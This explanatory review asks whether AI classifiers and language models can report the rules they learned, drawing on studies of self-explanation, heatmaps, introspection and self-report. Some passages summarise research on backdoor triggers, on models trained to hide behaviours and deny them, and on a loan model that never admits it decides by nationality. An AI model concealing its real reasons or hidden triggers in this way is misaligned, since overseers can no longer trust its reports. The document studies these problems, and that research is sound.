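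When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest possible change, the models usually changed too little. On a task about people's incomes, the average success rate fell from 97.14% to 36.30%. Across all models and tasks, only 14.9% of the proposals were the smallest change that worked. Telling one model to predict its own answer to each candidate before choosing raised its success rate on the house task only slightly, from 21.44% to 23.34%.

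Larger models may be better at editing a text so that their own label for it changes. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten language models on film reviews and pairs of sentences. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between general ability and success, perhaps because they also required the change to be as small as possible.

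Asking a model to identify the key evidence before editing can make its edit look better without making it more faithful. When Kalyvas and colleagues did this, the edits overlapped more with the words people considered important but were less likely to change the models' labels.

VLMs also underestimate how much a change to their input will change their answers. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) gave ten untuned VLMs part of the information for a task, such as a film's poster without its plot summary, and asked what they would answer if they had both. When classifying film genres, the models changed a median of 70.1% of their answers once the missing part was restored, but the median rate of change they predicted was below 10% on every task.

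Part of that gap came from the prompt, which told the models they could repeat their answer if the missing part would add nothing. Without this hint, two of the models predicted changes for a median of 32.0% of the films instead of 10.3%, but they still predicted too few changes in most of the reworded tests.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that language models' explanations help an observer predict the models' answers to related questions. The naturalist could try this with a colleague by giving the reason "pale band" and asking which edits would change the label. The colleague would probably expect every band edit to change it and no bark edit to do so. These predictions would be wrong for 92 of the 100 band edits and 71 of the 100 bark edits.

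### Does label training shift the evidence?

Fine-tuning on labels may itself make a classifier more likely to be right for the wrong reason. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied this in CLIP, ALBEF and BLIP, using four image collections, including dogs and birds. These models served purely as classifiers and wrote no explanations. The researchers instead used heatmaps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to the score for the correct class. They counted the evidence as valid if at least half of the heatmap's total value fell on the object. Their two measures are

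prediction trustworthiness = correct with valid evidence / all correct predictions

inference reliability = correct with valid evidence / all predictions with valid evidence

The table gives averages over the models and collections.

| Training | Accuracy | Trustworthiness | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 71.3% | 56.7% |
| Final classification layer only | 72.5% | 64.8% | 75.7% |
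| Matching images to text, as in CLIP's original training | 81.0% | 68.0% | 81.7% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.6% | 67.0% | 83.5% |

After fine-tuning, the models were right more often when they focused on the object, but a larger share of their correct answers rested on invalid evidence. Wang and colleagues suggest that training encourages shortcuts, such as relying on a background that goes with a class, as bark does with the moths.

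Trustworthiness could also have fallen because fine-tuned models get more images right, and the extra ones may be those in which the object is small or hard to pick out. Going by the averages, trustworthiness would fall from 71% to 67% if nothing changed for the images that the models already classified correctly and about 59% of the newly correct ones had valid evidence. Comparing only the images that a model got right both before and after training would show whether this explains the fall.

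The effect of standard fine-tuning also varied, with ALBEF's trustworthiness on a collection of everyday objects falling from 76.3% to 49.0% and one CLIP model's trustworthiness on birds rising from 30.6% to 55.4%. The researchers attribute the exceptions to ALBEF and BLIP, which had learned little about birds before fine-tuning. This doesn't explain the rise in CLIP, which already classified 52.3% of the birds correctly.

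A heatmap can suggest that a classifier is using the background, but it can't replace an edit test. If the heatmap highlights the whole moth, the naturalist still won't know whether the classifier uses the band, the antennae or the bend in the wing.

### Getting the reason from inside the classifier

TEXTER, a method from Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto's *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, puts a classifier's internal features into words without prompting the classifier for an explanation. It estimates how much each internal unit contributed to a label and keeps the top six. It then generates an artificial image that strongly activates those units, and translates the classifier's vector for that image into one that CLIP can compare with text. The three closest phrases from a list of 130 become the explanation. A language model writes 100 of the 130 from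 the class name, and a VLM writes the other 30 from the photograph.

In one example, a classifier mistook a water snake for a stick insect. TEXTER's phrases included "slender antennae", apparently because twigs in the background looked like parts of an insect. The photograph shows no antennae, but the phrase may explain the mistake. The moth classifier's "pale band" accurately describes its photograph but doesn't explain the label.

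For many classifiers, the artificial images captured something relevant to the label. A standard vision transformer gave 99% of them the same label as the original photograph when a sparse autoencoder was first used to separate its internal features, compared with 11% without the autoencoder.

The evidence for the phrases themselves is weaker. Yamauchi and colleagues scored them by their similarity to the artificial images. For one classifier, TEXTER scored 0.227, against 0.207 for a method that uses the whole photograph and 0.205 for random phrases. The measure is biased towards TEXTER, because TEXTER chooses its phrases to match those same images. The researchers also tested the effect of removing and restoring the image regions that match the phrases, which is closer to an edit test.

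The TEXTER paper applies its method to conventional classifiers, so using it on a fine-tuned VLM would take further work. TEXTER can't find a feature that is missing from its list of phrases. The bend in the moth's wing would probably be missing, and the bark would appear only if one of the two models happened to generate a phrase about it. The naturalist could add "resting on bark" to the list herself, then swap the bark for a leaf to check any match.

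## Can a model report a rule it learned only from labelled images?

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on labelled images alone and then asked it for the rule without showing it an image. The closest evidence comes from language models trained on text. Some could describe a tendency they had picked up from examples, but others couldn't state rules they followed almost perfectly.

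The naturalist would run this test on her moth classifier by starting a new conversation, attaching no photograph, and asking what separates species A from species B. If she attached a photograph, the model could describe that moth and make up a rule to fit it. Without a photograph or earlier answers, it can use only its weights and the wording of the question.

### Three ways to get the rule right

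Suppose the model answers "B has a pale band", and an edit test shows that its labels depend on the band. It could have reached this answer in three ways.

The model may have used general knowledge. A field guide in its original training data might mention the band, and even a model trained on no text about these species could guess that moths differ in their wing markings.

A model that reports the rule may have inferred it from its own outputs. If it can look back at the photographs it labelled B, it can search for what they have in common, as could anyone else who saw the same photographs and labels.

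The last possibility is privileged access, which is knowledge a model has of itself that an outside observer of its behaviour lacks. If the classifier had it, questioning the classifier could reveal things that an observer couldn't learn from any number of its labels.

Researchers use three controls to rule out other explanations when a model states its rule correctly. First, they invent classes, such as computer-drawn moths sorted by a randomly chosen rule, so the model can't repeat a description from a field guide. Second, they ask an untuned copy of the model the same question to measure how often a guess would be right. Third, they train a second model on the first one's answers. If the second model can state the first model's rule equally well, the first model's success is not evidence of privileged access.

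For example, the naturalist could invent 40 pairs of classes and train a separate classifier on each. Suppose the classifiers output the correct rule for 24 of the 40 pairs, the untuned model for 6, and second models trained on the classifiers' labels for 22. Training would then account for most of the classifiers' success, since 24 is far more than 6. The difference of 2 rules between the classifiers and the second models, or 5 percentage points, has a margin of error of about 22 points, so it is no evidence that the classifiers have special access to their own rules.

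She would still have to check each rule against the labels, in case a classifier had learned a different rule from the one she chose.

### Rules learned from labelled text

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) describes an early test of this kind on text. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a 2020 language model, on short strings of words such as "song rome rain snow paris". Each string was labelled True or False according to a simple rule, such as whether it contained the word "lizard". Some strings had small changes, such as "gato" in place of "cat", meant to expose a model that had learned a slightly different rule.

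The fine-tuned model labelled more than 90% of new strings correctly on ten kinds of rule, with and without such changes. When the researchers asked it to state the rule in its own words, it got none of 200 right. Further training on correct explanations left the score at 0% for seven of the ten kinds. The model did better at choosing between two candidate rules, but before the further training it beat chance on only about half of the kinds.

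This test was easier than the naturalist's in one respect, because a careful reader could have worked out the rule from the labelled examples in the prompt. Sherburn and colleagues also accepted an unexpected rule if it matched the model's behaviour on a wide range of inputs. But this version of GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, which may have made it especially bad at answering such questions.

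Without fine-tuning, GPT-4 correctly stated 72% of the rules from the three kinds it applied best. It had 64 labelled examples in its prompt and could have inferred the rules from those. The result shows that GPT-4 could state such rules, but not that it could report a rule stored in its weights.

Newer models have failed too. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, describes training Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b on several tasks, including an invented board game on a four-by-four grid in which a piece can capture only from certain squares. The models learned to choose good moves without writing any reasoning, which resembles training on labels. But when the researchers asked for the rules in a new conversation, Llama made up false ones and gpt-oss-20b kept saying it didn't know the game. When the researchers let the models reason in writing during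 training, the models again learned to play but couldn't state the rules.

One of the same team's experiments shows why an untuned control matters. The team trained a model to look up two numbers in a table and add them, and it often described the addition correctly. They later realised that it had guessed "addition" about as often before any training.

These failures may have other causes. The models had learned their tasks narrowly and often did worse on slightly changed versions. Long training on chess, another of the tasks, also damaged the models' ability to explain anything about chess, even though the researchers had mixed in general training data. A moth classifier that can't state its rule may likewise have lost some of its ability to talk about moths.

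### When the model already has a word for it

In *Connecting the dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) got better results with mathematical functions. They gave each function a meaningless name and trained GPT-3.5 only on pairs of numbers, x and f(x). The model could then write simple functions, such as x + 14, as computer code. In another test, they trained it on the distances between "City 50337" and known cities, and it could then identify the city as Paris.

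A commenter on the forum post about this work suggested that the model could already represent an idea like "subtract 176" and write it down, so training only had to connect the function's new name to that idea. The pale band may be a similar case, because a VLM has the words for it before training, but the slight bend in the wing is not, because the VLM has no existing word for it.

Even with simple functions, how well a model predicted outputs was only weakly related to how well it defined the function. In an informal check reported in the comments, one of the researchers found a correlation of only about 0.16, across models and functions, between accuracy on numbers outside the training range and success at writing the definition. For the function 1.75x, one model was right 82% of the time on such numbers, but the definitions it gave included 2x, 3.5x and 15.23x.

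Betley, Bao and colleagues extended this approach to a model's own behaviour in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o to always choose the risky option in multiple-choice questions about money. The training data never used words like "risk", yet the model later described itself as "bold", "aggressive" and "reckless". Another model, trained to write code with security flaws, described its code as insecure. The researchers had trained neither model to describe itself.

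On the forum, a sceptic suggested that training had made the model imitate people who take risks, who tend to call themselves risk-takers. One of the researchers replied that they had also used an unusual word game, in which the model had to get the user to say a particular word. The sceptic answered that a character trying to make someone say something is not unusual either. No familiar type of person calls banded moths "B", so if the sceptic is right, these results may not carry over to the moths.

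A later result is compatible with training having switched on something the model already had. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that the smallest possible LoRA adapter was enough to produce such self-descriptions. In this adapter, the matrices B and A shrink to a single column b and a single row a, so a layer computes

W₀x + b(a · x)

The added term always points in the same direction, b, and only its size depends on the input. Adding one fixed vector to the model's internal activations reproduced the full effect. The internal patterns also differed between kinds of behaviour, so there was no general mechanism for self-description.

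Betley and colleagues had less success with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. The models could often pick the right trigger from a list but couldn't name it when asked an open question. The researchers suspect the reversal curse, in which a model trained to go from A to B can't go from B to A. Adding some training examples in reverse order solved the problem.

The moth classifier could have the same difficulty. It was trained to produce a label from a photograph, but answering "What does species B look like?" requires it to describe the photographs from the label. The naturalist could therefore ask both an open question and a multiple-choice question whose options include the band, the bark and several false alternatives. A correct choice would be weaker evidence than a correct open answer, because she would have supplied the words.

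Sometimes a model doesn't mention a rule it has learned, even though it knows the words to describe it. For the forum post *Do models say what they learn*, researchers rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for approving every loan application from a Canadian and rejecting every one from an American. The model learned to follow nationality about 99.5% of the time but never gave nationality as a reason. It mentioned "Canadian" or "American" in 43.9% of its answers, usually while repeating the applicant's details, compared with 42.8% before training.

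That experiment tested the reasons the model gave for individual decisions. The researchers didn't ask for the general rule in a separate conversation, so the model might have been able to state it. It may also have avoided the subject because developers train chat models not to discriminate. That training would not discourage a classifier from mentioning bark.

### How much does each feature count?

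A statement of a rule can also be a set of weights. If a classifier relies on both the band and the bark, an accurate statement of its rule would give the approximate weight of each.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether language models could report such weights. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. "Macbeth", for example, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area. The researchers drew a random weight ω between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and the character always chose the option with the higher score:

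score = ω₁x₁ + ω₂x₂ + ω₃x₃ + ω₄x₄ + ω₅x₅

Each x is the option's value for one attribute, rescaled so that attributes are comparable. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character. The training examples showed the choices but never the weights.

The researchers then used each model's choices between new options to estimate the weights it was using. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The table shows how well the reported weights correlated with the estimated ones. The first column of figures compares the untuned model's reports with the weights the fine-tuned model used.

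| Model | Untuned | Trained on choices | Also trained to report weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The random weights and the untuned control rule out general knowledge as the main explanation. The models couldn't look back at their choices because the conversations were separate. The last column shows results for characters whose weights the models hadn't been trained to report.

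The study by Plunkett and colleagues is some of the best evidence that a model can report what it learned from examples, but it doesn't establish privileged access, because a second model trained on the same choices might report the same weights. They take no position on whether the models introspect.

The task was also easier than describing a photograph because the prompt named the attributes, so GPT-4o didn't have to discover that ceiling height mattered and find a name for it. The naturalist could similarly ask how much weight the model gives to the band, the bark, the antennae and the brightness of the photograph, but that list would leave out the bend in the wing.

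Accurate reports can also appear much later in training than accurate choices. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models. After 1,000 training steps, the choices of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only about 0.25 with the weights it was using. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. None of the smaller Qwen3 models learned to report accurately under the same training, and two ended with negative correlations.

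Atkinson and colleagues then removed parts of the training layer by layer. In the model that reported accurately, the learned weights were stored five or six layers earlier than in the one that didn't. The researchers suspect the information has to arrive early enough for the model's existing language machinery to use it. In a 14-billion-parameter model, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers made its reports much more accurate than training all of them.

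So a moth classifier that has just reached 90% accuracy may be unable to state its rule, but might be able to after more training. More training could also make it less able to do so, since long training on labels alone can destroy a model's ability to write. No one appears to have tested which effect would be stronger in a VLM.

### Does the model know anything an observer doesn't?

The main evidence for privileged access comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They trained a language model to predict properties of its own answers, such as the third letter of the answer it would give to a question. They then trained a second model on the first one's behaviour and compared how well the two predicted the first model's answers to new questions:

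self-prediction advantage = accuracy of the first model − accuracy of the second

Llama-3-70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o is the more capable model. Models still predicted themselves well after further training had changed their behaviour, but they did so badly when the answer was long, such as a story.

Readers of the researchers' forum post, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, objected that the training may only have taught the models to rephrase the question. A model would treat "What would be the third letter of your response?" as "What is the third letter of the answer?", and models tend to give consistent answers. The researchers replied that the model had to work out its answer and then a property of that answer without writing either down, and that untuned models did this poorly. They accept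 that the models may be simulating their own answers, which they consider a simple form of introspection.

Even if they are right, predicting an answer is different from identifying its cause. The moth classifier could correctly predict that it would label a certain photograph B by running its usual computation, without being able to identify the bark as the cause. Plunkett and colleagues make the same point about this experiment.

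*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises another objection. A model may predict itself better than another model does without introspecting, simply because the two differ in training data or general tendencies. The paper compared models' judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. According to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than other models' judgements did.

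Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue for a stricter definition, under which a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. They tested this with temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. A model might infer a high temperature from how strange its text looks, but so could any other reader. Models were no better at predicting their own temperature than that of other models.

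*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) introduces a benchmark meant to separate real self-knowledge from what an outside observer could infer, and finds that leading models have privileged access to information about themselves. But models that did well on one task didn't reliably do well on others, so a good score wouldn't show that a model could report how it classifies moths.

A different approach is to change a model's internal activations and test whether it reports the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted patterns that stood for particular concepts and asked models about their internal states. Because the researcher inserted the pattern, a correct report can't come from general knowledge. Lindsey concludes that the models have a limited form of introspective awareness, with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 doing best of those tested, but notes that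 it is unclear how the results apply under more natural conditions.

Detecting a change and identifying it are separate abilities. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Lederman and Mahowald (2026) in which models could detect an internal disturbance without reliably identifying its content. A moth classifier with only the first ability could report that something in a photograph mattered, but not that it was the bark.

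Rubin and colleagues then examined how hard the detection task is. They gave a language model, OLMo 3 32B, nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations while it processed one of them, and asked which one. The finished model was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. But a linear probe found the disturbed sentence 99.1% of the time, and 37.2% of the time even before the model had any training. The disturbance leaves an obvious trace, so a model can find it without a general ability to inspect its own workings. The model's accuracy also dropped to 37.7% when the researchers introduced the disturbance a few layers later.

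These studies make it plausible that language models have some privileged access, but none shows that this access extends to the rule behind a learned classification. The naturalist wants to know what her classifier relies on. She can learn this without privileged access if a second model, trained on the classifier's labels, can report that the classifier relies on the bark.

### Teaching a model to state its rules

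If models don't report their rules unprompted, researchers can train them to do so. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of fine-tuned copies of one language model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or always choosing the cheapest house. They trained a single LoRA adapter that, when added to any of the copies, made it describe its own behaviour. They then added the adapter to models whose behaviours it had never been trained to describe.

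The hardest test used 56 models that other researchers had trained to have a hidden behaviour and not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses. The guesses included the right behaviour 59% of the time when the investigator used the adapter, compared with 53% when it used the next-best tool. The adapter worked better on larger models. In a separate test on the Qwen3 family, its descriptions were correct 37.7% of the time for the smallest model and 77.3% for a model with 14 billion parameters. Without the adapter, the rate was below 10% at every size.

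The naturalist could try the same method by training many copies of her VLM to sort images by known rules, then training an adapter to state those rules. She could then add the adapter to her moth classifier, which would still have learned only from labels. But the adapter might learn to produce plausible rules, so she should also add it to the untuned VLM and ask about the moths. In Shenoy and colleagues' tests, the adapter sometimes invented behaviours. For example, 15.8% of answers from one group of models described the models as deliberately underperforming, although they weren't trained to.

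Another of their results is less promising for images. They tested the adapter on nine models trained to answer harmful requests written in a secret code. The investigators' summaries identified the harmful behaviour at least once for seven of the models, but the adapter never mentioned the code. The researchers explain that the names of the codes appeared only in the users' messages, which the models were not trained to produce. A classifier also never learns to produce the photographs it is given, so an adapter might report that the model sorts moths into A and B but leave out the band.

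### From pictures to words

All the experiments so far in this section used text. A commenter on the post about loans argued that models usually don't know what they have learned. As an example, the commenter claimed that a model trained on text and on videos couldn't talk sensibly about the videos unless its training also included data linking the two.

A co-author of the study by Betley and colleagues replied that models can report some of what they learn, citing the study. The commenter agreed that this was true in simple cases, but suggested that the model already had an internal feature for insecure code and that training had permanently switched it on. There was probably no equally simple feature for favouring Canadians.

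A VLM has data linking images to words, because its developers train it on captioned images. Captions can teach a model to name a pale band, so the argument is weaker for that feature than for the bend in the wing.

Some evidence suggests that what a model learns from pictures can affect its text. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) taught VLMs new nouns and found that they could learn from images alone whether a noun was singular or plural. The models then applied this correctly in sentences, much as they did with nouns learned from text. But a language model already has singular and plural as categories. Using a plural verb is also much easier than stating a rule, and BAGEL could not describe the shape of its fictional badge even though it could draw it.

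*RuleForge* (2026) describes a VLM trained to explain the rule behind a sheet of images, some that follow the rule and some that don't. The model can see the examples when it infers the rule, and its training includes rule statements, so the results provide little evidence about what a model trained only on labelled images can report. The naturalist could still use such a model for a second opinion, by showing it a sheet of moths that her classifier labelled A or B and asking what separates them.

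The naturalist can test a stated rule, wherever it came from, by having another model apply it. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes a text version of this test. Researchers teach a model a new word for a concept, ask it to describe the word, and then check whether it behaves the same way when the description replaces the word. The naturalist could give an untuned VLM the rule "B has a pale band" and moth photographs in which the band and the bark suggest different labels. If the VLM's answers match her classifier's labels on only 15 of 100 such photographs, while the rule "B sits on bark" gives 85 matches, the first rule doesn't describe how the classifier works.

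A classifier that can't state any rule may still be using a real visual difference. The standard human example is chicken sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks by sex. Philosophers often say that they can tell the sexes apart at a glance but can't explain how. *The Art of Chicken Sexing* (Horsey, 2002) examines this story.

The difference that expert chick sexers see can still be described. In 1987, the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar gave beginners brief instructions about the shape of one small bump on the chick, and the beginners then did about as well as experts at sexing chicks in photographs. Similarly, a classifier might answer "I don't know" when asked for its rule, even if it reliably responds to the bend in the wing. The naturalist could still find the bend by editing the wing in the images, and then describe it herself.
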